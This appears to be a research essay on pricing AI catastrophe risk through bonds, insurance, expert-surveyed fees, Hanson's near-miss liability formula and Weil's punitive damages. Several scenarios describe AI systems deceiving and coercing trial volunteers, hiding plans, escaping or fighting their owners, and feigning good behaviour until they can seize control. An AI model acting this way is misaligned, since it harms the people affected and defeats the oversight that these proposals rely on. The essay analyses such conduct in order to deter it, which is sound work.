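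Ordinary investors have far more money. Pain cites a forecast that alternative investments, such as hedge funds and private equity, will reach $24.5 trillion by 2028. If fund managers put 1% of that into AI catastrophe bonds, they would supply $245 billion, about 5% of the $5 trillion loss.

The coupon would be a problem long before the capital ran out. At a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year, Reti and Weil's formula puts the cost of covering $5 trillion at $25 billion to $35 billion a year. The line through Beazley's prices gives a coupon of about 5%, or $250 billion a year. By comparison, Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion.

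More capital might arrive after a disaster. Sponsors of natural-disaster bonds sold only about $1 billion to $2 billion a year at first, and growth accelerated after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, when reinsurance became scarce and expensive. A market for AI catastrophe risk that developed the same way would grow mostly after the first large loss, too late to compensate the victims of that loss.

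## Catastrophes after which nobody can be paid

Some people who worry about AI think it could kill everyone. A bond that pays out after the event, however large, couldn't compensate anyone in that case. Several economists, lawyers and AI researchers have therefore looked for ways to charge developers before a catastrophe happens.

### How much has to survive

A speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026) distinguishes human extinction from disasters that a society recovers from. For a financial instrument, it also matters whether the survivors have enough money to pay the claims.

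| What survives | Example | What investors lose | What victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts, markets and enough money | An accident that does $5 billion of damage | Up to the full cost | Full compensation |
| Courts and markets, but not enough money | An attack that kills a million people | Everything they invested | A small part of what they are owed |
| Nobody, or no working courts and markets | Human extinction, or a lasting collapse of society | Money they could not have used anyway | Nothing |

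A catastrophe much smaller than one that would shut down the courts could still exhaust the money available to compensate victims. In an interview with Filan (2024), *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil puts the largest liability policies at around $10 billion. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so such a policy would pay for roughly 1,000 deaths, while a million deaths would cost $10 trillion.

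If a judgment-proof developer caused a catastrophe that people survived, its backers would still lose everything they had invested and have to live with the loss. Extinction removes even that threat, because no investors would be left to bear the loss.

### Two bonds with the same price

Suppose a developer sells two one-year bonds that each repay $104. The bonds are identical except that holders of the second forfeit their money if AI causes human extinction. Investors put the chance of that at 0.1%.

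| | Ordinary bond | Bond with the forfeiture clause |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives (99.9%) | $104 | $104 |
| Humanity dies out (0.1%) | A claim to $104 that nobody can collect | No claim |

Let e be the chance of extinction and V the value of $104 to a holder who is alive to spend it. The ordinary bond and the bond with the clause are both worth (1 − e) × V + e × 0. Investors will therefore pay the same price for both, and the developer can add the clause without paying more interest. The clause gives buyers no additional reason to examine the developer's safety.

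A higher chance of extinction makes every bond less valuable, including both of these. If that chance is 0.1%, lenders who would otherwise accept 4% might want about 4.1% (1.04/0.999 ≈ 1.041), because they may not live to spend the money. They would want the same extra 0.1 percentage points from the US Treasury or a bakery chain as from the developer that created the danger.

Some investors may refuse to finance a dangerous developer because they don't want to die, but the forfeiture clause adds nothing to that motive.

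Insurance against extinction has the same flaw. An insurer could sell it for almost nothing because it would never have to pay a claim, so a law that made developers buy it would barely affect them.

The argument is weaker if people would see the catastrophe coming. Money would still be useful in the months before it, so a clause that took effect when a developer lost control of a model could cost bondholders something. But for this warning trigger to work, someone would have to detect the loss of control and prove it in time.

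### Betting on the end of the world

People who want to bet on extinction face the same difficulty, since the winner can't collect. In 2007, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed "The Apocalypse Bet", in which the more optimistic person pays first. If Ann expects the world to end in 2030 and Ben expects it to end in 2040, Ben gives Ann an ounce of gold a year until 2030. If the world still exists then, Ann gives Ben two ounces a year until 2040. Yudkowsky hoped that a market in such bets would show when people expected an apocalypse.

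The economist Robin Hanson objected that this is just a loan. The terms people accept depend on how impatient they are, whether they trust each other to repay, and when they expect the world to end. Ordinary interest rates already combine all three. Yudkowsky agreed that the idea didn't work.

Yudkowsky later made a bet of this kind anyway, with the economist Bryan Caplan. In *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan says that he paid Yudkowsky $100 in 2017, and that Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030. If Yudkowsky pays, Caplan will have earned about 5.5% a year above inflation.

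If Caplan could have earned 2% above inflation elsewhere, the $100 would have grown to $129, so the bet was attractive if he thought the world had at least a 65% chance of surviving. Yudkowsky's side is harder to interpret, because someone who borrowed $100 from a bank at 8% above inflation would owe $272 by 2030, and could sensibly take the bet instead even if certain that the world would survive.

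The optimist also has to trust the pessimist to repay. In the discussion of a €10,000 bet, *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, one commenter advised the pessimist to donate money directly to a campaign for pausing AI. Getting the same amount through a bet would mean locking up twice as much as collateral. People who expect the world to end soon want money they can spend now, and they can't spend money held as collateral.

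A law could turn the bet into a charge on developers by making each pay the public $1 billion today, to be returned with a fair return in ten years if humanity survived. Shareholders would recover the money in every future where they could spend it, so by the argument about the two bonds, the arrangement would cost them almost nothing. An early payment would therefore deter developers only if they didn't get it back.

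### Paying people before they are harmed

Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, proposed "apocalypse insurance", a payment that developers would not get back. A developer would pay everyone whose life it put at risk, before any catastrophe happened. Soares compares this to charging airlines for the small chance that a plane will crash into someone's house. If a risk is small and a company can profit enough from taking it, the company can pay people enough to accept the risk and still make a profit.

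Shareholders would bear this charge every year before any disaster, so it would affect them even if extinction came without warning. It would also be very large. Suppose a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing extinction, and a life is worth $1 million, a tenth of the regulators' figure. The developer would owe each of the world's 8 billion people $1,000 a year, or $8 trillion, which is 16 times the value of the $500 billion developer in the earlier examples. A developer that could spare $20 billion a year could afford the charge only if its annual risk of causing extinction were 1 in 400,000 or lower.

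Soares would not mind if these prices stopped AI development, but does not expect any government to adopt apocalypse insurance. He instead supports an international agreement to halt development.

Readers of the proposal raised several problems. One reader would accept a 16% chance of death for $1 million, but would refuse any sum if already worth $50 million. If developers needed everyone's consent, a single rich person could stop them, so a government would probably have to set one price per life. The payment would then be a tax on risk, with the proceeds shared equally among the public.

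Soares would also let developers pay partly with the future value of their technology. Critics consider this a large loophole, because a developer could promise humanity part of a fortune that may never exist and pay nothing today. Shares in the company would be a more convincing payment, because existing shareholders would own less of the company if everything went well.

Somebody would still have to estimate the risk. The fee would double if the estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.2%, and nobody could use a record of past extinctions to determine which estimate was right.

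### Asking experts to set the fee

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that a government charge developers a fee for each training run above a certain size, based on a survey of experts. In return, the government would cover the developers' liability for disasters that private insurers can't insure.

A government could pay victims of a survivable disaster, but Trout acknowledges that neither it nor anyone else could pay damages after extinction. The part of the fee that covers extinction would be a tax on risk, like apocalypse insurance, except that the government would keep the money.

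A government agency would estimate the harm from each kind of disaster, and the experts would estimate its likelihood. The experts would include the developers, who know most about their models but would like a lower fee. Forecasters are normally rewarded for being right, but nobody could be rewarded after a disaster that killed everyone. Trout therefore suggests the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method Drazen Prelec published in 2004 that scores people's answers by comparing them with one another instead of with what happens.

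1. The agency asks how likely a particular disaster is within a year of a certain training run. In this example, experts choose one of three ranges.
2. Each expert also predicts what share of the others will choose each range.
3. The agency compares the typical prediction for each range with the share of experts who chose it. Experts who chose a range receive the score ln(actual share / predicted share), where ln is the natural logarithm.
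4. A second score rewards experts whose predictions about the others were accurate.
5. The agency pays each expert according to the combined score.

| Expert's answer | Typical prediction | Actual share | Score for giving that answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01% | 40% | 25% | −0.47 |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 45% | 45% | 0 |
| Above 0.1% | 15% | 30% | +0.69 |

The highest-scoring answer in the table is the one that was more common than people predicted. Experts can't see the table before they answer, but they can reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence that others share it. An expert who believes the risk is above 0.1% might predict that 25% of the others will agree, while experts who disagree might predict 10%. The first expert should expect the group to underestimate how common that answer is, and so expect to score highest by answering honestly.

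This works only if the expert expects most of the others to be honest too. Trout would ensure that independent experts far outnumbered developers, fine anyone who colluded, and reward whistleblowers. Participants would not be allowed to run their own surveys shortly beforehand, because they would then predict answers from the survey rather than from their own knowledge.

A developer would still be tempted to lie. If a fee of $10 billion depended on the average of 200 estimates, a developer that answered zero instead of the average would save $50 million. The agency could offer a larger reward for honesty, but it would be cheaper to follow Trout's other suggestion and leave out a developer's own estimate when calculating its fee. Developers could then affect only their rivals' fees, which Trout expects to discourage them from colluding to report low risks. It might also encourage them to exaggerate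 the risks, since each would benefit if its rivals paid more.

The survey method rewards experts for reporting what they believe, even if they all make the same mistake, so honest answers can still produce a wrong estimate. It also can't make specialists and generalist forecasters agree, whose estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of eight. Trout says the few available studies support the theory but that researchers need to test it further.

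The questions the agency asks determine how a developer could lower its fee. Trout criticizes the old indemnity fees for nuclear plants, which depended on a plant's maximum power output and so gave owners no reason to run it more carefully. But Trout's sample question covers any AI trained with a given amount of computing. A fee based on the answer would reward a developer for training a smaller model, but not for making a large one safer. To reward safety, the agency would need to ask about each developer separately.

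Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research through quadratic financing, in which developers choose projects to support and the government adds more to those with many supporters. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, it would receive (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $16 million, of which the government would pay $12 million. If one developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing, because (√4)² is 4. The formula would help fund research that benefits every developer but that none wants to pay for alone.

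### Fining developers for near misses

Approaches that use surveys and fees make developers pay for a risk they may not believe in. Courts could instead wait for an accident that people survive, and make the developer pay for the catastrophe that might have happened.

Hanson's *Foom Liability* makes this argument about "foom", a scenario in which an AI improves itself so fast that its owners lose control and it kills everyone. Many things would have to go wrong for this to happen, so Hanson expects far more near misses than extinctions. For example, an AI might try to hide its plans and get caught, or escape but be too weak to do much damage. If near misses were expensive enough, developers would work hard to avoid them, and in doing so would also avoid the worst case.

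Hanson would make developers strictly liable, as the law already does for people who use dynamite or keep pet tigers, and make them carry insurance. They would owe damages of

D = (M + H) × F^N

H is the harm to the victims. N is the number of the following eight conditions that contributed to it: the AI improved itself, acted as an agent, could do a wide range of tasks, intentionally deceived people, greatly changed its values, fought its owners for control, or stole other people's property, or its owners monitored it negligently. Hanson lets lawmakers choose M and F, provided that M is more than 0 and F is more than 1.

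The choice of F matters a great deal. The table assumes that H and M are both $10 million.

| Conditions that contributed | Damages if F = 3 | Damages if F = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 million | $20 million |
| 3 | $540 million | $20 billion |
| 5 | $4.9 billion | $2 trillion |
| 8 | $131 billion | $2,000 trillion |

Because M is added to the harm, even a nearly harmless accident can be costly. With F = 3, Anthropic would owe $270 million if a court found that three conditions had contributed to Claude's false homicide tip and treated the harm as zero.

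Yudkowsky, who is far more pessimistic than Hanson, said the rule might help if it applied worldwide. Weil is less convinced. Hanson wanted a formula partly to limit the discretion of judges and juries, but Weil told Filan that courts would still have to decide what counts as self-improvement, for example. Weil also sees no reason to give all eight conditions equal weight. The formula doesn't include the probability of extinction, so the damages could be far too high or too low for the risk the developer took.

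Other people would fine dangerous acts even if no accident followed. Extinction Bounties, a website that adapts another of Hanson's ideas, proposes very large fines for a short list of practices that could end civilization. Anyone who exposed a violation could collect a bounty, and insurers would guarantee the fines so that developers could not avoid paying by going bankrupt. However, lawmakers would have to know in advance which practices to list.

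### Weil's punitive damages

Weil wants courts to estimate the risk behind each accident. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of an AI that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. When it can't find enough volunteers honestly, it deceives and coerces people into joining. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total.

Suppose a jury also finds that deploying this AI created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for, with an average harm of $1 trillion. The expected harm is 0.2% × $1 trillion, or $2 billion. Divided among the 100 victims, that would give each $20 million in punitive damages (damages beyond the harm the victim suffered), on top of the $100,000.

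Weil's general formula for one victim's punitive damages is

S = U × (V/T) × (E/A)

U is the expected harm from catastrophes that nobody could pay for, V is the victim's own harm, and T is the expected harm from accidents that the developer could pay for. E measures how closely the victim's type of injury is linked to the larger danger. It is 1 if precautions that halve such injuries would also halve the larger danger, and 0.2 if they would reduce it by only 10%. A is the average of E across the survivable accidents. If E were 0.2 and A were 0.5, each victim in the drug trial would receive 40% of the $20 million, or $8 million.

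The $20 million figure assumes that the accident was certain to happen. If the chance was only 10%, a developer that would owe $2 billion afterwards would face an expected cost of just $200 million. Applied strictly, the formula corrects for this by raising the damages per accident as survivable accidents become rarer. At a 10% chance, the expected survivable harm (T) would be $1 million instead of $10 million, so each victim would receive $200 million. The total would be $20 billion, which brings the developer's expected cost back to $2 billion.

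Not all of the money has to go to victims, who might otherwise receive thousands of times what they lost. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, suggests putting part of it into an AI safety fund, and Hanson would spread most of the extra money more widely.

### Testing the proposal on extinction

Suppose a developer has a 0.5% chance each year of causing an accident that people survive, and a 0.1% chance of causing extinction. As before, there are 8 billion lives at $1 million each, so extinction would cost $8,000 trillion. For the expected damages to equal the expected harm, the award after each survivable accident would have to be

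(0.1% × $8,000 trillion) / 0.5% = $1,600 trillion

This is more than ten times the world's annual output. A developer worth $500 billion would go bankrupt after paying 0.03% of it. Its owners' expected loss would be 0.5% of $500 billion, or $2.5 billion a year, compared with an expected harm of $8 trillion.

More frequent near misses would lower the award. The last column shows the owners' expected loss in the first year, allowing for the chance that no accident happens.

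| Survivable accidents per year, on average | Survivable accidents per extinction | Award after each accident | Owners' expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 5 | $1,600 trillion | $2.5 billion |
| 0.1 | 100 | $80 trillion | $48 billion |
| 1 | 1,000 | $8 trillion | $316 billion |
| 100 | 100,000 | $80 billion | About $500 billion |

The expected damages are $8 trillion a year in every row, which no developer could afford. But owners who expect an accident every year know they will probably lose the company, so they have a strong reason to make the model much safer or not release it. If they expect one every 200 years, they might well accept the risk.

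Weil acknowledges this limit in *Your AI Breaks It?*. With 1,000 warning shots per catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but 10 warning shots would probably be too few. With $10 billion of insurance, punitive damages would need 800,000 warning shots to deal with the extinction in this example. Weil's original paper assumed that insurers could cover $1 trillion, which would reduce the number to 8,000.

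Even in the first row, the damages would have some effect. A safety measure that halved the number of survivable accidents would save the owners $1.25 billion a year, enough to justify the $1 billion measure in the earlier examples. But the owners would save just as much if the measure did nothing to prevent extinction.

Weil's formula should prevent this by increasing the award as accidents become rarer. If a developer halved its accidents without reducing the extinction risk, the award would double to $3,200 trillion. But the owners can lose only $500 billion either way, so the increase would not affect them. Weil admits that developers might eliminate the accidents they can be sued for without reducing the larger danger, and bankruptcy makes this more likely.

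American courts would probably not award such damages anyway. They normally require malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to let punitive damages greatly exceed the victims' losses. In the drug trial, the punitive damages are 200 times the losses. Weil considers legislation more likely than a change by the courts. Strict liability would be a much smaller step, but the law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that even this is unlikely under current law (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026).

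Trout adds that the correlation between small accidents and large ones would be hard to estimate, and that developers might consider good lawyers a less risky investment than safety measures. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models. Weil's damages could make this worse, since an internal report that a model might have killed everyone would be the best evidence for a very large award.

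### Would compulsory insurance help?

Weil's main proposal for dealing with developers who ignore the threat is to require liability insurance, with higher minimum coverage for more dangerous models. A developer could release a model only if it could find insurance it could afford or raise enough capital from investors to insure itself. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* argues that insurers would be more cautious than developers who underrate the danger or don't expect many warning shots.

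This is a good answer if the developers are wrong about how often accidents happen. An insurer that expected an accident every ten years would charge accordingly, whatever the developer thought. But if warning shots are rare, the insurer would agree with the developer and charge very little. With a 0.5% annual chance of an accident and $20 billion of cover, the insurer's expected loss would be $100 million a year. The insurer would also have no more to lose from extinction than the developer's shareholders do.

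Regulators could not fix this by requiring cover for the full $1,600 trillion. Nobody could sell that much cover, so the requirement would amount to a ban. *Foom Liability*, a response to Hanson's piece of the same title, suggests requiring the most ambitious developers to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. Its author at first thought liability for foom would be almost a total ban on advanced AI.

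A developer that insured itself would bear a cost even if nobody expected a warning shot. In the earlier examples, shareholders' returns exceed Treasury interest by 16 percentage points, so setting aside $20 billion would cost $3.2 billion a year. If the required amount rose with the danger, the requirement would work like Trout's fee, and regulators would again need an estimate of the danger.

Weil (2024) accepts in *The limits of liability* that combining strict liability, insurance and punitive damages would not work for dangers that are unlikely to produce warning shots. For those, Weil would consider requiring developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model, as drug companies must before selling a drug. Weil still supported the combination in February 2026, when Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk on it.

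### When preventing smaller disasters also prevents extinction

Reti and Weil's proposed catastrophe bond could never pay out after extinction. They still expect it to make extinction less likely, because the safety practices that would earn a developer a lower coupon would also help prevent the worst disasters.

Measures that prevent smaller disasters can also help prevent catastrophes when both have the same causes. Better isolation would have prevented the break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, and it might also stop a more capable model from escaping. A safeguard that stops a model from helping with small biological attacks may also stop it from helping with a pandemic.

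Suppose the bond persuades a developer to halve the failures that cause survivable disasters. How much this reduces a 0.1% risk of extinction depends on how much of that risk comes from the same failures:

| Share of extinction risk with the same causes | Extinction risk afterwards |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.05% |
| 80% | 0.06% |
| 10% | 0.095% |
| 0% | 0.1% |

The share is likely to be low if the main danger is a model that behaves well until it is powerful enough to take control. Weil contrasts the AI in the drug trial, which reveals its faults early, with one that serves its users faithfully while it waits for a better opportunity. The second model would cause few accidents and pass many inspections, so its developer would pay a low coupon. Training away visible misbehavior would lower the coupon further. If the model learned only to hide its intentions, the developer would lose warnings that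 might have led the company to stop.

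## Whether the cost would change what developers do

A charge that developers pay before a disaster could help by changing how they build and release models, even if nobody could be compensated afterwards. For that to happen, investors have to notice the danger and charge more for it, and the charge has to matter to the people making those decisions.

### How much cover would matter to Anthropic

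Suppose Anthropic sold $100 million of Reti and Weil's bonds, and a better safety score cut the coupon from 14% to 10%. Anthropic would save $4 million a year. Its revenue is running at about $81 billion a year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), so the saving equals about 26 minutes of sales. Anthropic also expects to incur $451.6 billion of purchase and lease commitments by the end of 2030, or roughly $300 million a day, almost all for computing.

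Shareholders would hardly notice the saving either. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reports that the $83 listing price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, which implies about 18 billion shares. If investors valued a permanent saving at 20 times its yearly amount, $4 million a year would add less than half a cent to each share. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares rose by about $14 on their first day.

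A small saving can still affect whether a developer takes a cheap precaution. The table shows how much cover Anthropic would need before the saving from a four-point cut in the coupon matched the cost of various precautions.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Cover needed |
|---|---|---|
| An extra outside audit | $2 million | $50 million |
| Delaying a model, at the cost of a tenth of one month's revenue | $0.68 billion | $17 billion |
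| The safety measure in the first example | $1 billion | $25 billion |
| Delaying a model, at the cost of a full month's revenue | $6.75 billion | $169 billion |

Anthropic could afford $25 billion of cover, which would cost 3–4% of its revenue at these coupons. Finding investors would be harder, because $25 billion is almost half the size of the catastrophe bond market in mid-2025. If five developers each sought that much cover, they would need more than twice the size of that market.

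A reserve needs no outside investors. Under the proposal that ties reserves to token revenue, Anthropic would free $16.2 billion by moving from a 30% requirement to a 10% one, if all its revenue counted. That would save it $2.6 billion a year, assuming the same 16-point gap as earlier between shareholders' returns and Treasury interest. A 6-point gap may be more realistic for a company that has just listed, and Anthropic would then still save about $1 billion a year.

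Ordinary lenders could also have some influence, since a developer with large computing commitments will probably need to borrow. One extra percentage point of interest on $100 billion of debt costs $1 billion a year. But a lender who put the chance of losing the whole loan in a catastrophe at 0.1% a year would add only about a tenth of a point to the interest rate.

Even with enough cover, much of the incentive could be lost if inspectors miss improvements or managers discount the savings. Suppose a developer has $25 billion of cover, and the $1 billion measure halves its expected loss from 2% to 1%. At the middle of Reti and Weil's range, the coupon would fall from 12% to 6%, saving $1.5 billion. If inspectors detected only half the improvement, the saving would be $750 million. If managers also gave a dollar saved on the coupon half the weight of a dollar of sales, they would treat the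 saving as $375 million and reject the measure.

### When insurance makes companies more careful

Insurers have long charged dangerous industries for risk, so their record is the best available evidence on whether such charges change what companies do. Trout uses it to explain why insurance sometimes reduces harm and sometimes increases it.

Suppose a company ought to spend $100 million a year on safety, but competition has pushed its spending down to $40 million. It buys insurance and cuts spending to $30 million, because the insurer will now pay for accidents. If the insurer's inspections and conditions then raise spending to $60 million, insurance has made the company safer. Now suppose the company was spending $95 million before it bought insurance. If it then cuts spending to $70 million and the insurer raises it only to $85 million, insurance has made the company more dangerous.

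Insurance therefore has most to offer where companies were already careless. Trout expects them to be careless about rare disasters that hurt outsiders. Customers can stop buying a product that injures them, but people who live near a chemical plant have no such influence over its owner. The insurer must also make an effort, which is more likely when it has a few large customers and can't learn what to charge from small losses. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get disproportionate attention.

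The evidence mostly fits this theory. Studies of insurance for frequent, minor pollution found that it sometimes led to more pollution and at best helped a little. Insurance appears to have reduced the harm from oil spills and leaking storage tanks. American drivers who let insurers monitor them in exchange for possible discounts became about 30% safer. However, they had chosen to be monitored, and other drivers might respond less. Trout also cites strong evidence that car insurance can make drivers less careful.

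Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, adds the example of workplace accidents. In the 1910s, American states made employers clearly liable for injuries, and insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Insurers probably deserve some of the credit, but machinery and working practices were changing anyway, and we can't tell from the figures how much of the fall was due to insurers.

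The main warning comes from cyber insurance, where insurers have sometimes supplied lawyers after an attack who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company itself, in case the findings became evidence of negligence. This lowered the insurer's expected payments but left the company less able to prevent the next attack. Trout proposes strict liability, under which a company gains much less by hiding its carelessness.

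Evidence from nuclear power is mixed on whether insurance makes operators safer. Trout credits insurers with part of a more than tenfold fall in critical safety incidents at American plants. But Three Mile Island's owners already had liability insurance when the accident happened, and federal regulators and the industry's own inspectors tightened their standards afterwards.

### Managers who fear losing a race

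AI catastrophes seem to fit the conditions under which insurance helps, since they would be rare, would mostly hurt outsiders and could come from only a few companies. But Trout notes that insurers struggle with deliberate misuse and fast-changing technology, and a pandemic started with a model's help would involve both.

Trout asked whether a $20 billion liability, about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company, would bankrupt the leading developers. In 2025 it would not have bankrupted Google or Microsoft, but it quite possibly would have bankrupted several startups. Anthropic was then worth about $60 billion. Its listing has since raised $81 billion, most of which went to the company, so it could probably pay. Trout concluded, with some surprise, that inability to pay was not the main reason developers take too little care.

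That conclusion holds only for losses about as large as insurers can cover. No developer could pay the damages from a $5 trillion catastrophe in full. But the conclusion suggests that a few billion dollars of cover would achieve little if its only effect were to give developers more to lose.

Trout puts more weight on the race for customers and for more capable models. A developer that stops to investigate a rare danger may fall behind immediately, while the benefit is uncertain and rivals share much of it. Startup founders also tend to be unusually optimistic and willing to take risks.

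Trout doubts that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would behave very differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times. This is only an intuition, but it is plausible because the required amount would not depend on how safe their models were. At a 6-point gap, holding $80 billion in idle cash costs $4.8 billion a year. A developer that could halve that cost by passing independent tests would have a much stronger reason to try to pass them.

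Extra costs can also make a struggling company less careful. Trout draws on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which companies want to survive as well as make money. If an accident is the most likely cause of bankruptcy, they may take even more care than they should. If weak profits are the bigger threat, they cut safety spending to stay in business. Weak profits may no longer threaten Anthropic's survival, since Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* that the company was profitable on an adjusted basis. A large coupon could do more harm at a developer that was running out of cash.

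Investors' losses might not worry managers much. Anthropic's founders, for example, can outvote all its other shareholders on most matters. Such control protects managers from shareholders who want more caution, but also from those who want faster growth.

One remedy is to pay managers partly in the instrument itself. Credit Suisse paid some of its bankers' bonuses in awards that it could write off like its CoCos, but the bank still failed. Founders with billions of dollars in shares would probably care even less about such a bonus. Trout prefers a common insurer that would impose the same minimum standards on every developer, so a careful company wouldn't fall behind. This could keep all competitors from taking some dangerous shortcuts, though it would not end the race.

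### If investors expect a rescue

Investors charge less for a risk if they expect the government to bear the loss. When OpenAI was valued at $500 billion, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested in an interview that the company might get a federal "backstop". The White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, ruled out a bailout, and Altman backed away from the idea. In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, Leicht argues that OpenAI gains from seeming too important to fail even without a bailout, because the impression reassures the companies and countries that fund its expansion.

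Leicht doubts that a bailout would happen, because OpenAI employs few people compared with the carmakers that the US government rescued in 2008–2009, other companies could use its data centers, and AI is unpopular. These arguments are about a financial collapse. After a catastrophe, voters would probably be even less willing to rescue the developer responsible, although the government might still want the developer's models kept running or kept secure.

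The government could also help a developer indirectly by paying for the emergency response or compensating victims. Trout suggests charging for such help in advance, but governments often set prices badly. The American terrorism insurance program, for example, charges flat rates, and only after an attack. Trout cites evidence that insurers took more risk under it than under similar programs abroad.

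A law could instead allow the government to save a developer's operations only after shareholders and junior lenders had lost everything. Investors might doubt that the law would be enforced, since Credit Suisse's shareholders were also supposed to lose everything first and still received UBS shares. Catastrophe bonds are less exposed to this problem because their buyers have already handed over the cash, and a government that wanted to spare them would have to reimburse them with public money.

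### Investors who spread or hedge the risk

An investor who lends to a developer can hedge by betting against its shares or buying insurance against its default. Whoever takes the other side then bears the risk of loss and will want payment for it, so hedging does not remove the charge. But the lender, who still has the right to enforce any safety conditions in the loan, now has less reason to do so.

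Investors charge less for a risk when they spread their money across many investments. At an expected loss of 2%, Reti and Weil's 12% coupon includes 10 points for uncertainty and other costs. If investors came to charge only the expected loss, halving the risk would save a developer $1 million a year on a $100 million bond instead of $6 million. The price would not fall that far, because an AI disaster could hit most of an investor's portfolio at once. Still, the multiple on Beazley's cyber bonds fell by more than a third in about a year. A healthier market for AI bonds would lower developers' costs but also give them less reason to be careful.

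Small investors also have little reason to inspect the developer. If 100 funds each hold $1 million of the bond, each has an expected loss of $20,000 a year, and none will spend $200,000 on an inspection. A rule could require a lead investor to keep a large unhedged share. After the 2008 crisis, American regulators required companies that package loans into securities to keep 5% of the risk in many cases. A 5% share of $25 billion of cover would be $1.25 billion, enough to justify serious inspection, but 5% of $100 million would be only $5 million.

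### Auditors who depend on the developer

Before the 2008 crisis, banks that sold mortgage bonds chose and paid the agencies that rated those bonds, and many of the top-rated ones failed. An AI developer that paid for its own safety score would create the same conflict of interest. On $25 billion of cover, one percentage point on the coupon is worth $250 million a year, far more than any likely audit fee. An instrument large enough to influence a developer would therefore also give the developer more to gain from a lenient auditor.

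AI Frontiers argued against letting developers hire their own auditors, and there is good evidence that how auditors are paid matters. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their work. The auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less. Bond buyers or regulators could choose AI auditors in the same way and bill the developer.

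This would not solve everything, because a model's intentions are harder to measure than factory smoke and an auditor still depends on the developer for access. Trout and colleagues propose accrediting outside auditors and having insurers run or require tests themselves. Insurers have their own money at risk, but they may be too trusting. In one survey, nearly half of underwriters at the Lloyd's insurance market thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

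### Developers that move elsewhere

A developer could avoid a compulsory bond or reserve by moving to a country that did not require one. Leicht mentions a similar risk, that without favorable American policies, AI progress would slow or move to other countries, often rivals.

The usual way to keep companies from avoiding a rule by relocating is to apply it to every company that sells in the country, wherever it is based. At current prices, Anthropic would be unlikely to give up its American customers to avoid paying $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion a year. A threat to leave the American market would be more credible if the required cover ran into the hundreds of billions.

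A sales rule does not apply to a developer that trains a model abroad and uses it only internally. That model could still escape or help its owner overtake developers that were paying for cover. Only an agreement among the main AI countries, or control over the chips such a developer needs, would close this gap. Either would be much harder to achieve than an insurance law.

### Inspection, disclosure and a public price

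The best argument that these instruments would change what developers do depends less on the size of the coupon than on what developers must do to get cover. If the law required cover and an insurer refused to provide it, the developer would have to stop selling. Each week of delay would put about $1.6 billion of Anthropic's revenue at risk.

Insurers already use this power. Trout reports that cyber insurers have agreed to require protections such as a second proof of identity when employees log in. They also scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on yearly questionnaires. An AI insurer could require outside tests before each major release and a secure environment for dangerous experiments, neither of which would need new science.

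Insurers could also limit how fast developers expand, even if they can't tell which company is safer. Premiums that rise with computing power or sales would make rapid expansion more expensive. Trout considers this worthwhile when competition is pushing the whole industry to move too fast. But a developer would gain nothing from safety work that the insurer could not see.

Disclosure helps investors notice the danger. Trout and colleagues want governments to require reports of severe AI incidents, as American securities rules already do for cyberattacks, and to set up a voluntary, anonymous database of other incidents. They also suggest that insurers demand a technical account of what went wrong before settling a major claim. Any penalty gives developers an incentive to hide bad results, which these duties would partly offset.

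A published price could influence people who don't care about the money. Anthropic's directors, for example, must consider the public as well as shareholders. A $4 million increase in costs would not worry them, but they might worry if investors raised Anthropic's coupon from 10% to 14% while a rival's stayed the same. A regulator deciding which company to inspect first might worry too.

There is some reason to trust risk estimates from people with money at stake. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year), which was much closer to the actual rate than a government report's estimate of once in 20,000. But insurers also failed to foresee the September 11 attacks, which cost them $32.5 billion. Trout concludes that insurers price dangers fairly well, but only once they know to look for them.

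### Compared with safety rules

A government could instead order developers to take precautions. If it required the $1 billion measure in the earlier example, developers would have to adopt it regardless of what their investors believed or how little coverage they had. A regulator could also block a release when nobody expected a survivable accident before a catastrophe, the case in which liability and insurance work least well.

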